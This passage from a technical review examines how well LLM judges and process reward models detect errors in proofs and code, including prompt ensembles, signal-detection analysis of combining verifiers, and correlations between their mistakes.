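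In some settings, models rarely find fault. *RPCBench* (2026) tests whether they notice faulty premises in requests for recommendations. Eleven models objected to 24 of 4,400 sound requests (0.55%) and missed about half of the faulty ones. The same kind of model rejects a quarter of correct programs when acting as a reviewer, but the two tasks differ too much to attribute the gap to the instructions alone. A direct test would change only whether the prompt implies that an error exists, and none of these experiments did that.

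### Repeating an error, or repairing it

Prompts do not account for the difference between strong and weak judges. Over the same three prompts, Naik and colleagues found that the smaller models missed more errors than the frontier models, by 13.3 points on average, while the false-alarm rates differed by only 1.1 points. The smaller models are therefore not just more lenient but worse at telling flawed proofs from correct ones, and nearly all of the weakness shows up as misses. (These models are still much stronger than the 7-billion-parameter judges in ProcessBench, some of which rejected almost everything.)

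The team read critiques in which judges had accepted flawed proofs, to see how they had missed the errors. In one case, a proof combined inequalities invalidly, and the judge, gpt-oss-120B, repeated the combination in its critique and approved it. In another, the proof's case analysis was incomplete, and the judge made up the missing justification and passed the proof.

Silent repair is an easy mistake to make. Suppose a proof that n² + n is always even considers only even values of n. A judge might reason that when n is odd, n + 1 is even, so n(n + 1) is even, and accept the proof. The judge's reasoning is sound, but the odd case appears only in its critique, not in the proof. Naik and colleagues report that both kinds of mistake are common in all the models they studied, though they do not give counts.

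Judges are probably more likely to accept a bad argument if it reads well. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's solutions. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the flawed mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. The comparison used problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the difference does not come from Qwen3-32B failing only on harder problems. Weaker models often contradict themselves, which a judge can notice without following the mathematics, while stronger models tend to carry an early mistake through consistently. This may be why weak judges caught so few errors in Hard2Verify.

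### When the judge cannot solve the problem

Judges often work out their own answer and compare it with the solution they are checking. If their answer is wrong, they may reject a correct solution. Zhou and colleagues sorted 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning by how often 15 models solved them. As the problems got harder, the judges accepted fewer correct solutions, while the share of flawed solutions they rejected showed no clear trend. On hard problems, the judge's own answer contained a mistake in 39.1% of the false alarms.

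That is good evidence for this cause, but the true share could be higher or lower, because a language model did the counting and a mistake in the critique may not have caused the verdict. Zhou and colleagues also counted a solution as correct whenever its final answer was right. Solutions to hard problems often reach the right answer despite a faulty step, so some of these "false alarms" may have been objections to real errors.

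Being able to solve a problem helps a judge check solutions to it. On problems of medium difficulty, a judge's accuracy rose almost linearly with its success at solving problems. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at about 65%, even for the best solvers. A judge that has the correct answer does not need to solve the problem itself, which is probably why the judges in the study by Vaugrante and Hagendorff were so accurate on very hard questions.

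Pandit and colleagues are more optimistic about judges that can't solve the problem. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check their own proofs, and each model classified steps with an accuracy higher than the share of steps it had written correctly. But this is a low bar, because a model that gets 70% of its steps right can classify 70% of them correctly by accepting every one.

### Demanding more justification than the task needs

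A judge may follow a solution perfectly well and still reject it for leaving something unsaid. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested how much the prompt contributes to this. Their material was explanations of moral judgements about a picture and a short text. People had checked that the original explanations were sound, and the researchers then inserted one kind of error into each flawed version. They gave a model judge three prompts. The general one asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. Another defined three types of error: an omission, a contradiction and an invented detail. The last added an instruction to check whether a necessary premise was missing. The results, in per cent, were:

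| Prompt | False alarms on sound explanations | Omissions caught | Contradictions caught | Invented details caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General question | 20 | 31 | 75 | 82 |
| Error types defined | 20 | 79 | 98 | 99 |
| Search for missing premises added | 50 | 90 | 82 | 80 |

When the judge searched for missing premises, its detection rate for omissions rose by 11 points, but its false alarm rate rose by 30 and it got worse at noticing the other two types of error. Defining the error types in the prompt made the judge better at finding all three without adding false alarms. A prompt can therefore make a judge better at telling correct steps from wrong ones, as well as change how strict it is.

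How much an explanation or proof may leave out is partly a matter of opinion. When two annotators disagreed about whether an explanation was sound, they usually disagreed about a borderline omission. On the two proof datasets marked out of seven, Naik and colleagues counted only full marks as correct, so a judge that accepted a six-mark proof despite its small gap counted as having missed an error. When they counted six marks as correct too, most models' scores changed.

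Judges of code sometimes reject a program for not meeting a requirement that isn't in the task. Jin and Chen collected 4,190 explanations for wrongly rejecting a program. In 14.1% of them, the judge relied on a requirement it had added, and in another 11.7%, it had misread the requirement.

### Invented faults

Other objections have no basis in the work. In 48.2% of those explanations, the judge claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without naming an input on which it would fail. In a further 13.2%, the judge alleged boundary mistakes, such as using "less than" instead of "less than or equal to". Complaints about style or speed were rare.

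A judge can be right to reject a solution but misidentify the error. When the judges rightly rejected buggy HumanEval programs, they nearly always described the symptom correctly but identified the type of bug in only 44% to 65% of cases, depending on the judge. On the first-error task, such a judge could recognize that a solution is flawed and still name the wrong step.

Jin and Chen removed many false alarms by running the rejected program and the judge's corrected version on the same tests, then overturning the rejection if the original passed. This cut the average false-alarm rate on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3%, while the miss rate rose by a percentage point or two for most judges. The method doesn't work for written proofs, which can't be run, but a second model can check the faults a judge reports.

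Invented faults were already a problem in 2024. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model that OpenAI trained to critique code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and then rated critiques of the altered programs, and CriticGPT learned from the ratings. It caught many more of the inserted bugs than experienced programmers paid to review code, but it also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial complaints much more often than they did, though less often than ChatGPT.

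The more faults a critique lists, the more likely it is to include the real one, and the more likely it is to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues found a way to adjust this trade-off. For each program, they generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest

score = *R* + λ*n*

where *R* is a predicted quality rating, *n* is the number of passages that the critique objects to, and λ is a number that the researchers set. A larger λ favours longer critiques, which find more bugs and invent more. It plays much the same part as the threshold of a PRM.

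People working with CriticGPT did better than CriticGPT alone at any setting of λ. They started from its critique and often deleted comments. Their critiques contained fewer invented faults and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own, though more than those of reviewers working alone. Training also improved the trade-off. CriticGPT caught more bugs than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training, and a larger share of its claims were true.

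Some apparent false alarms were real errors that people had overlooked. CriticGPT flagged problems in many answers from ChatGPT's training data that one reviewer had rated flawless. When other reviewers saw these answers with the critique, they agreed in 24% of cases that it had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without a critique, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

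### Twelve prompts and a vote

If different prompts help a judge find different errors, a set of prompts might catch nearly all of them. Naik and colleagues looked for such a set using 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, 140 of them flawed. GPT-5 Mini described the error in each flawed proof with the help of reference proofs and marking rubrics, and the team checked 15 of the descriptions. Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, then wrote and revised prompts for the judge, gpt-oss-120B. A prompt got credit for an error only if the judge's objection matched the description.

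The search produced 12 prompts that together found all but 3 of the 140 errors (the paper elsewhere gives the number missed as 5). No single prompt found nearly as many. The strictest, Extreme Skeptic, found 108. It instructs the judge to assume that a proof is incorrect until convinced otherwise. Another, Proof Repair, uses the judge's tendency to repair proofs silently. It has the judge fix the proof, then reject it if it needed fixing. Two of the prompts, Strict Grader and False Lemma Verifier, led to different verdicts on 51% of the problems.

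These numbers probably overstate how well the prompts work, because Claude Code tuned them on the same 140 proofs. It was told to avoid hints about particular problems, but one prompt mentions removing an edge from a star-shaped graph, which looks like such a hint. With the same prompts, gpt-oss-20B found 137 errors and Qwen3.5-35B found 90, and only about 85% of these matched the descriptions.

Individual prompts also led to false alarms on up to 37.3% of correct proofs. Rejecting a proof whenever any of the 12 prompts led to an objection would produce many more. If each prompt led to a false alarm on just 10% of correct proofs, independently of the others, this rule would reject 72% of correct proofs.

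Claude Code therefore ran a second search for the best balanced accuracy. The resulting ensemble calls the judge 12 times. Five calls use the same general grading prompt, and seven use specialized prompts, such as one for checking whether the conditions of each theorem hold. Some of the new prompts also include an instruction to overlook trivial gaps. The ensemble accepts a proof if the judge accepts it in at least 8 of the 12 calls.

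The number of votes required sets the ensemble's strictness. If each call accepts a proof with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least *k* of the 12 accept it is

P = Σⱼ₌ₖ¹² C(12, *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ʲ

where C(12, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* calls out of 12. Suppose that *p* is 0.8 for correct proofs and 0.4 for flawed ones. The ensemble would then accept these shares:

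| Votes needed to accept | Correct proofs accepted (%) | Flawed proofs accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 99.6 | 33.5 |
| 8 | 92.7 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 55.8 | 0.3 |
| 12 | 6.9 | 0.0 |

Requiring more votes to accept a proof can only turn acceptances into rejections, so misses fall and false alarms rise. A threshold of eight is slightly stricter than a simple majority, which suits models that miss many errors. But rejecting a proof still takes five objections, so an error that only one specialized prompt reveals will get through.

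Naik and colleagues report that the ensemble raised the open models' balanced accuracy by up to 9.1 points and their self-consistency, the share of proofs that get the same verdict in three separate runs, by up to 15.9 points. On ProofBench, Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy rose from 75.5% to 85.2%, slightly ahead of the frontier models. That gain of 9.7 points exceeds the reported maximum, so the 9.1 may be an average over datasets. On IMO-GradingBench, gpt-oss-120B with the ensemble had a false-alarm rate of 14%, the lowest of the models compared. Naik and colleagues also give its miss rate as 14% and call this well below GPT-5.2's 5%, so at least one of those figures must be wrong. Since the searches drew on IMO-GradingBench, the gains on the other two datasets are better evidence that the method works.

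Merging the 12 prompts into one long prompt did about as well as an ordinary prompt. Running the best single prompt 12 times also did worse than the ensemble, even though the researchers chose its voting threshold afterwards to fit the results. They attribute this to correlated votes. Repeated calls with the same prompt tend to give inconsistent verdicts on the same proofs, while prompts aimed at different faults are less likely to fail on the same proofs.

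## When combining two imperfect verifiers can help

The ensemble that Naik and colleagues built calls one judge twelve times, and combining the votes helped more when different prompts made the judge fail on different proofs. A judge and a PRM provide only two votes, so it is easier to work out when combining them helps. In an invented example, the judge flags 80% of flawed solutions and 30% of correct ones, while the PRM flags 50% of flawed solutions and 10% of correct ones. Flagging a solution here means reporting an error anywhere in it, even at the wrong step.

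This pair fits the pattern Sun and colleagues describe. The judge raises three times as many false alarms as the PRM but misses 20% of the flawed solutions, compared with the PRM's 50%. If opposite error patterns were enough to make a good combination, combining these two verifiers should work well.

### Strictness and discrimination

Signal detection theory is a standard way to analyse yes-or-no decisions about uncertain evidence. It assumes that a verifier gives each solution a suspicion score and flags the solution if the score passes a threshold. A PRM's score runs the other way, so a low PRM score means high suspicion. In the simplest version, suspicion scores are normally distributed for both correct and flawed solutions, with the same spread but a higher average for flawed ones.

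Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between them, so a strict verifier has a low *c*. If *H* is the share of flawed solutions that the verifier flags and *F* the share of correct ones, then

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)  and  *c* = −(z(*H*) + z(*F*)) / 2

where z turns a percentage into the point on the standard normal curve that has that share of the curve below it. For the judge, z(80%) is 0.842 and z(30%) is −0.524, so d′ is 1.37. The results for the pair are:

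| Verifier | *H* (%) | *F* (%) | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 80 | 30 | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| PRM | 50 | 10 | 1.28 | 0.64 |

The judge and the PRM are almost equally good at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, and differ mainly in strictness. Changing the PRM's threshold would remove most of that difference without combining the two. If the PRM's threshold were set so that it flagged 30% of correct solutions, as the judge does, it would flag 78% of flawed ones.

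Moving the threshold can also improve a single verifier. Setting *c* to zero would raise the PRM's balanced accuracy from 70% to 73.9%, but the judge's only from 75% to 75.3%. A fair test of a combination should therefore compare it with each verifier at its own best threshold.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are misses. Unlike *H*, *F* and *c*, this share depends directly on the mix of flawed and correct solutions. With equal numbers of each, the invented judge has a leniency of 40% and the PRM 83%. If only one solution in ten is flawed, the same judge's leniency drops to 7%.

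Real verifiers often differ in discrimination too. In the first version of LSR-Ben, the rejection rates give a d′ of at least 1.18 for GPT-5.2 and at least 0.75 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. These are minimums because late answers count as misses. If a third of the misses were late answers, about the proportion that Yeadon and colleagues found in physics, the values would be 1.50 and 1.23. On either assumption, the PRM is both less strict than the judge and worse at the task, so the invented pair is a favourable case.

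### Combining two verdicts

The simplest combinations use only the two verdicts. Assume for now that the errors are independent, meaning that among flawed solutions, the chance that the PRM flags one is 50% whether or not the judge flagged it, and likewise 10% among correct ones. The possible outcomes then have these shares:

| Who flags the solution | Flawed solutions (%) | Correct solutions (%) |
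|---|---|---|
| Both | 40 | 3 |
| Judge only | 40 | 27 |
| PRM only | 10 | 7 |
| Neither | 10 | 63 |

Rejecting a solution when either verifier flags it catches 90% of the flawed solutions but also rejects 37% of the correct ones. Balanced accuracy is 76.5%, only 1.5 points above the judge alone. Rejecting a solution only when both verifiers flag it catches 40% of the flawed solutions and rejects 3% of the correct ones. Balanced accuracy is then 68.5%, below either verifier alone.

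The table shows why the gain is so small. Both verifiers flag the same solution 13 times as often when it is flawed as when it is correct, so agreement is strong evidence of an error. When only one verifier flags a solution, the ratio is only about 1.5, whichever verifier it is. The either-flags rule marks a solution as flawed on this weak evidence alone, while the both-flag rule ignores it.

Balanced accuracy understates the value of the both-flag rule. A judge with a d′ of 1.37 could match the pair's 3% false-alarm rate by moving its threshold, but it would catch only 30% of the flawed solutions, compared with 40% for the pair. The either-flags rule has a smaller advantage, catching 90% at a 37% false-alarm rate, compared with 85% for the judge alone. Both rules therefore improve discrimination, and the both-flag rule could suit someone who can tolerate only very few false alarms.

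### Combining two scores

A verdict hides how suspicious the verifier was. A PRM that scores a step just above the threshold and one that scores it at 0.99 both return "correct". If both verifiers provide scores, the user can add them, with more weight on the better verifier, and apply one threshold to the total. For independent errors, the best weighting gives

d′ = √(d₁² + d₂²) = √(1.37² + 1.28²) = 1.87

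where d₁ and d₂ are the values for the judge and the PRM. With a neutral threshold, balanced accuracy would be about 82.6%. That is 6 points more than the either-flags rule achieves with the same verifiers. A judge would have to give a number for this to work, such as the probability of an error that Yeadon and colleagues asked for, and someone would have to find the weights using labelled solutions.

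Independence is the doubtful part. Both verifiers may struggle with long solutions or unfamiliar notation, or trust a confident tone. Let *r* be the correlation between their scores among solutions of the same kind, all flawed or all correct. (In a mixed set, the scores of any two useful verifiers will correlate anyway, because both are more suspicious of flawed solutions.) The best weighted total then has

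d′² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2*r*d₁d₂) / (1 − *r*²)

For the invented pair, the benefit shrinks quickly:

| *r* | d′ of the combined score | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.87 | 82.6 |
| 0.4 | 1.58 | 78.6 |
| 0.7 | 1.44 | 76.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.37 | 75.4 |
| Judge alone, best threshold | 1.37 | 75.3 |

At a correlation of 0.7, adding the PRM raises balanced accuracy by about one point. At about 0.94, which is d₂/d₁, the best weight for the PRM is zero. A weaker PRM reaches this limit at a lower correlation. One with a d′ of 0.75 would add nothing to this judge at a correlation of 0.55, because the judge's score would already contain all the useful information in the PRM's score.

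Correlation reduces the benefit of combining verdicts in the same way. At *r* = 0.7, the either-flags rule would catch 82% of the flawed solutions and wrongly reject 32% of the correct ones. Its balanced accuracy would be 75.1%, practically the same as the judge's alone.

### Why average rates are not enough

In the extreme case, the judge flags every solution that the PRM flags, along with others. Their error patterns are still opposite, with rates of 80% and 30% for the judge and 50% and 10% for the PRM. But rejecting a solution when either flags it now gives the same verdicts as the judge alone, and rejecting only when both flag it gives the same verdicts as the PRM alone.

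The same four rates are also consistent with much better or much worse results. In the best case for the either-flags rule, the PRM catches every flawed solution the judge misses, and its false alarms all fall on correct solutions the judge already rejects. In the worst case, the PRM catches no errors the judge missed, and its false alarms all fall on correct solutions the judge accepted.

| How the PRM's flags overlap with the judge's | Flawed solutions caught (%) | Correct solutions rejected (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
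|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 100 | 30 | 85.0 |
| Independent | 90 | 37 | 76.5 |
| All among the judge's | 80 | 30 | 75.0 |
| Worst case | 80 | 40 | 70.0 |

Adding the PRM could therefore raise balanced accuracy by 10 points or lower it by 5, and we cannot tell which from the average rates. The change is half the difference between the percentage of flawed solutions that only the PRM flags and the percentage of correct solutions that only the PRM flags. If the two verifiers' errors are independent, these percentages are 10% and 7%, so balanced accuracy rises by 1.5 points.

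Showing that two verifiers make a useful pair thus requires their verdicts on each of the same solutions, not just opposite average rates such as those in LSR-Ben. A study could summarize these verdicts by counting the solutions that both verifiers flag, only the first flags, only the second flags and neither flags, separately for flawed and correct solutions. These eight counts are enough to calculate the result of any rule based on the two verdicts.

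Errors on flawed and correct solutions need to be counted separately, because merging them can make a pair of verifiers look better than it is. If the invented pair's errors are independent within each group and the groups are the same size, merging the groups produces a slightly negative correlation (−0.05) between the two verifiers' errors. The judge's errors are mostly false alarms and the PRM's are mostly misses, so they tend to occur on different solutions. The correlation reflects this difference in strictness and doesn't show whether one verifier catches the errors that the other misses.

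The labels should also come from outside the verifiers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as the truth whenever at least 90% of their 60 judge configurations agreed, which labeled 553 of the 600 items. This may be reasonable when the judges are given the correct answer. But when nearly all the judges make the same mistake, this method labels their verdict as correct, so the data don't show the error they share.

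### Two answers to the first-error task

On the first-error task, both verifiers can reject a flawed solution but name different steps, so a rule for combining them also has to choose between the steps. If GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B made mistakes independently, together they would locate 52.1% of the errors in LSR-Ben. But that figure counts an error as located if either verifier names the right step, and when the two disagree, a user doesn't know which to believe.

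One option is to take the earlier of the two steps that the verifiers flag. If the verifiers erred independently, this rule would raise the share of errors located only slightly, from 34.7% for GPT-5.2 alone to 37.4%, because an early flag from either verifier overrides a correct answer from the other. Early flags would rise from 34% to 45% of the flawed solutions, and the share of correct solutions accepted would fall from 76% to 62%. Balanced F1, calculated from these averages, would fall from 47.6 to 46.7, so adding the PRM would make the result slightly worse even with independent errors.

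Another option is to keep GPT-5.2's answer whenever it flags a step and use the PRM's answer only when GPT-5.2 flags none. This rejects the same solutions but would locate up to 43.1% of the errors, for a balanced F1 of up to 50.9. It works better because the PRM can no longer replace a step the judge identified correctly. To compare such rules on real data, a study would need to report the two verifiers' results jointly, showing how often each combination occurs on flawed solutions when each verifier can flag a step that is too early, correct or too late, or flag none.

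### Measured correlations between judges

Researchers have measured how often verifiers err together, but mostly among judges. The highest correlations come from asking the same model repeatedly. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) formed juries by sampling one model several times on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky choices between two answers. The samples' errors had correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax models.

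This is a different quantity from *r*. It measures how consistently one judge is right or wrong about the same item when asked again, while *r* is the correlation between the scores of two different verifiers. A value near 1 means that nearly every item is one the judge almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. For the smallest Qwen3 model, two samples would differ in correctness on only about 1% to 3% of the items. Its accuracy was 46.3% with one sample, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. (Independent votes would have lowered it to about 43%, since a majority vote magnifies errors when each vote is wrong more often than right.)

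For juries of this kind, predictions that assumed independent votes were typically off by 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar, while predictions that used the measured correlation were off by 0.8. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have with independent votes, so using different models does not make the votes independent.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured it for judges from seven model families. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and the right answer was the majority view of 100 people. For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated φ, the correlation between their errors when each error counts as 1 and each correct answer as 0. The average was 0.391, and the pairs ranged from 0.161 to 0.603. Kohli converts the average φ into an effective number of independent judges,

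*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)φ)

which for nine judges is 2.2. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. Shared difficulty seems to explain only a small part of this overlap. Kohli simulated independent judges whose error rates depended on the right answer and on how much people disagreed about the item, and the majority vote of these simulated judges was right about 94% of the time. However, grouping items by human disagreement may leave out much of what makes an item hard for a language model. Where people were divided, some of the judges' shared "errors" may also be defensible readings.

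A φ of 0.39 would leave the invented pair with little to gain from being combined. At their error rates, an *r* of 0.7 corresponds to a φ of 0.40 among flawed solutions and 0.38 among correct ones. Even if the judge flags every solution the PRM flags, φ is only about 0.5, because two verifiers with different error rates can't err on exactly the same solutions. φ therefore has to be compared with the highest value that the two error rates allow.

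### Accuracy and independence together

Low correlation between judges' errors is not enough either, as Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. Their judges chose the better of two responses from RewardBench, a benchmark for models that rate responses. The frontier models GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Five small open models were right 66% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.20. The error correlation between a frontier judge and an open one averaged only 0.07.

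Mixing frontier and open judges improved accuracy on one dataset but not on another. On RewardBench, a panel of six frontier and five open judges was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%. The three frontier judges averaged 71% there and the open ones 65%, so the added votes were not much worse than the existing ones. Independent errors help most when the two verifiers are about equally good. Unlike a weighted score, a simple vote cannot give a weaker verifier less weight.

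An average correlation can also be misleading. In experiments, Hossain and colleagues made some judges fail together. When the failures were concentrated in a small group, the measured correlation could drop while the majority's verdicts became less reliable. This is another reason to publish joint verdicts instead of a single correlation.

It is hard to predict which models will make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models with the same developer or base model. Hossain and colleagues also find that strong judges share errors, but on RewardBench the errors of frontier judges from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as those of three Gemini models (0.40). Choosing a PRM and a judge from different companies may help, but this needs testing.

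### Between a judge and a PRM

We have not yet found a published measurement of the correlation between a PRM's errors and a judge's errors on the same solutions. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) combines judges with reward models. Its method estimates each verifier's accuracy from how often pairs of verifiers agree, using very few labelled answers. This assumes that any two verifiers' verdicts are independent once one knows whether the answer is correct.

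If that assumption fails, the method can treat shared errors as evidence of accuracy. Let *D* be *H* − *F* for each verifier, which is 0.5 for the invented judge and 0.4 for the PRM. When half the solutions are flawed and the errors are independent, the covariance of the two verdicts is a quarter of the product of the two *D* values, or 0.05. If the judge also flags every solution the PRM flags, the covariance is 0.135. Someone who assumed independence would then infer a product of 0.54 instead of 0.20 and greatly overestimate how accurate both verifiers are. In practice, the method uses up to 33 verifiers and discards poor ones, which may limit this error. But Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains from extra verifiers to correlated biases on hard examples.

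The closest available measurement comes from a different task, grading work against written criteria. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) examines two models that do this, Jev and Perplexity's Decider. Like most PRMs, they return probabilities without writing anything, so their errors might differ from those of judges that reason before they answer.

Rao and Callison-Burch found that three judges usually repeated Jev's most confident errors. They examined the 84 wrong grades in which Jev was most confident, 12 from each of seven datasets, and the judges gave the same wrong grade 96.0% of the time. The expected rate was 50.3%, based on how often each judge gave that grade to other items with the same criterion and the same right answer. For the Decider, the rates were 86.5% and 47.9%. The overlap was greatest where Jev was most confident, which is where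 a combined system would be most likely to rely on it. Systems that used Jev first, and one of these three judges only when Jev was unsure, were at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single model.

Some of the overlap may not be error, because in the datasets with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed. One exception to the overlap was a set of learners' essays, where the judges repeated the Decider's confident errors no more often than expected, although they were wrong about those essays too.

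Grading essays and dialogues is very different from finding a false step in a proof, so these rates may not carry over to PRMs. But one likely cause of the overlap is that the Decider is built on a general language model and trained partly on labels from a close relative of one of the judges. This could apply to PRMs too, since they are also built on general language models, and those trained on a judge's labels, like some of the Qwen team's, may miss the same errors as that judge.

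## Combinations that have been tried

If a PRM trained on a judge's labels tends to miss the same errors as that judge, adding labels from a second source to the training data may help. Developers have also built single models that reason like a judge and score steps like a PRM, and others have combined separate verifiers during checking. Only some of these combinations have been compared with the better of their parts.

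### Agreement between two kinds of label

Zhang and colleagues labelled each training solution twice, once by the Monte Carlo method and once by prompting Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to look for the first error. They kept a solution only if both methods put the error at the same step or both found none. In the pens problem, the Monte Carlo method can easily put the first error at step 4, because some continuations from step 3 repair the subtraction. If the judge correctly put it at step 3, the filter would discard the solution.

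The table shows how PRMs trained on each kind of label did on ProcessBench. The last two rows come from a larger set of solutions.

| Training labels | Samples | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 40.1 |
| Judge | 860,000 | 46.5 |
| Only where both agree | 350,000 | 46.3 |
| Monte Carlo | 3 million | 40.2 |
| Only where both agree | 1.5 million | 66.5 |

In the smaller experiment, the filter beat Monte Carlo labels and matched the judge's labels, while needing only about 40% of the samples. In the larger experiment, it beat Monte Carlo labels by 26 points, but there was no PRM trained on the judge's labels alone, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from requiring agreement. The amount of data clearly mattered, since the score with the same filter rose from 46.3 to 66.5 when the number of samples grew about fourfold. A PRM trained on the judge's labels might have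 improved as much with the same increase.

The filter helped much less when the PRM learned from soft labels (the fraction of continuations that succeed), raising its score only from 40.2 to 49.3. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because soft labels still give many correct steps a value below 1, which blurs the difference between correct and wrong steps.

The filtered data should give the PRM few correctly labelled examples of faulty steps that lead to right answers. Monte Carlo estimation usually labels such a step "correct". If the judge notices the fault, the two methods disagree and the filter discards the solution, but if the judge misses it, the solution stays in with the wrong label.

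The published results partly fit this. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, trained on filtered data, located 48.4% of the errors in olympiad solutions with right answers and 58.1% (calculated by subtraction) of those in solutions with wrong answers. On the easier MATH problems, the two rates were nearly equal (68.1% and 68.0%). The PRM trained on human labels also did somewhat worse on olympiad solutions with right answers, so the filter may not be the cause.

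The same PRM did better than the judge that helped to label its training data, missing far fewer errors but raising a few more false alarms. Averaged over the four problem sets in ProcessBench, the PRM located 63% of the errors and accepted 89% of the correct solutions, while Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct located 46% and accepted 93%. The PRM probably did better because Monte Carlo labels use the known right answer to each problem, which the judge's prompt did not include. Agreement between these labels and the judge's therefore brought in information that neither a judge nor a PRM has when it checks a new solution, so this success is weak evidence that combining their verdicts would work as well.

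### Labels with opposite mistakes

*SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych) proposed a way to label steps that uses fewer tokens. A language model receives the solution and a written reference solution, matches each step to the relevant parts of the reference, and labels the step correct or wrong with a short explanation. Labeling the whole solution in one pass used fewer than half as many tokens as producing Monte Carlo labels by sampling continuations from every step, which the paper describes as a tree-search method.

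On 56 MATH solutions that people had labelled by hand, the two methods were almost equally accurate, at 76.2% of steps for SPARE and 76.4% for Monte Carlo labels. But they made different mistakes. These rates follow from the published recall figures:

| Steps checked | Labels | Wrong steps missed (%) | Correct steps flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match one reference step | SPARE | 30 | 16 |
| Match one reference step | Monte Carlo | 15 | 33 |
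| Need several reference steps | SPARE | 33 | 19 |
| Need several reference steps | Monte Carlo | 13 | 49 |

SPARE works much like a judge, yet it missed more errors than the Monte Carlo labels, which raised more false alarms. The pattern in LSR-Ben would suggest the reverse. The Monte Carlo false alarms are less surprising, since the small model that completes the solution from each step often fails even when the step is sound.

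Rizvi and colleagues call the two methods complementary and suggest combining them. They did not try it. For steps that match one reference step, d′ is about 1.52 for SPARE and 1.48 for the Monte Carlo labels, so the two are almost equally good at telling correct steps from wrong ones and differ mainly in strictness. (For the steps that need several reference steps, SPARE is somewhat better, at 1.32 compared with 1.15.)

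Keeping only the labels on which the two methods agree could still help. If their mistakes were independent, the methods would agree on about 64% of the wrong steps and 62% of the correct ones in the first group, and between 7% and 9% of the agreed labels would be wrong. Each method alone mislabels between 15% and 33% of steps, depending on the kind of step. More than a third of the labels would be discarded, though, and the benefit would shrink if both methods tended to mislabel the same steps.

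PRMs trained on SPARE's labels alone were very lenient. The better of the two, built on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, accepted 85.0% of the correct olympiad solutions in ProcessBench and located 11.1% of the errors. The other, built on Llama 3, accepted 87.6% and located 3.3%. Training on labels that miss many errors would be expected to make PRMs lenient, but Rizvi and colleagues also used far fewer training samples than most PRM developers, which may have contributed.

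### Models that write before they score

Generative PRMs train on step labels, as plain PRMs do, but they also write out their reasoning about each step before giving a verdict. A program can then compute a score from the verdict.

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, trained such a model, ThinkPRM, on only 1,000 written critiques. They had QwQ-32B-Preview critique solutions from PRM800K and kept a critique only if its verdict on every step matched the human label. The 1,000 critiques contained about 8,000 step labels, and the team trained several reasoning models on them.

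The fairest comparison is with the same models used as judges before the training, and its result depends on the judge's prompt. The main prompt asked for a critique and a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution. Khalifa and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked for the first wrong step before the verdict. The table gives F1 scores for the verdict on the whole solution, which are not comparable with balanced F1 on the first-error task.

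| Model | Problem set | Judge: yes or no | Judge: first wrong step requested | ThinkPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-14B | OlympiadBench | 72.8 | 77.7 | 87.3 |
| R1-Qwen-14B | Omni-MATH | 67.8 | 76.6 | 85.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | OlympiadBench | 50.6 | 65.4 | 73.1 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Omni-MATH | 55.5 | 69.0 | 73.2 |

Training added 15 to 23 points over the weaker prompt but 4 to 10 over the better one, so the better prompt alone accounted for between about a third and three quarters of the apparent gain.

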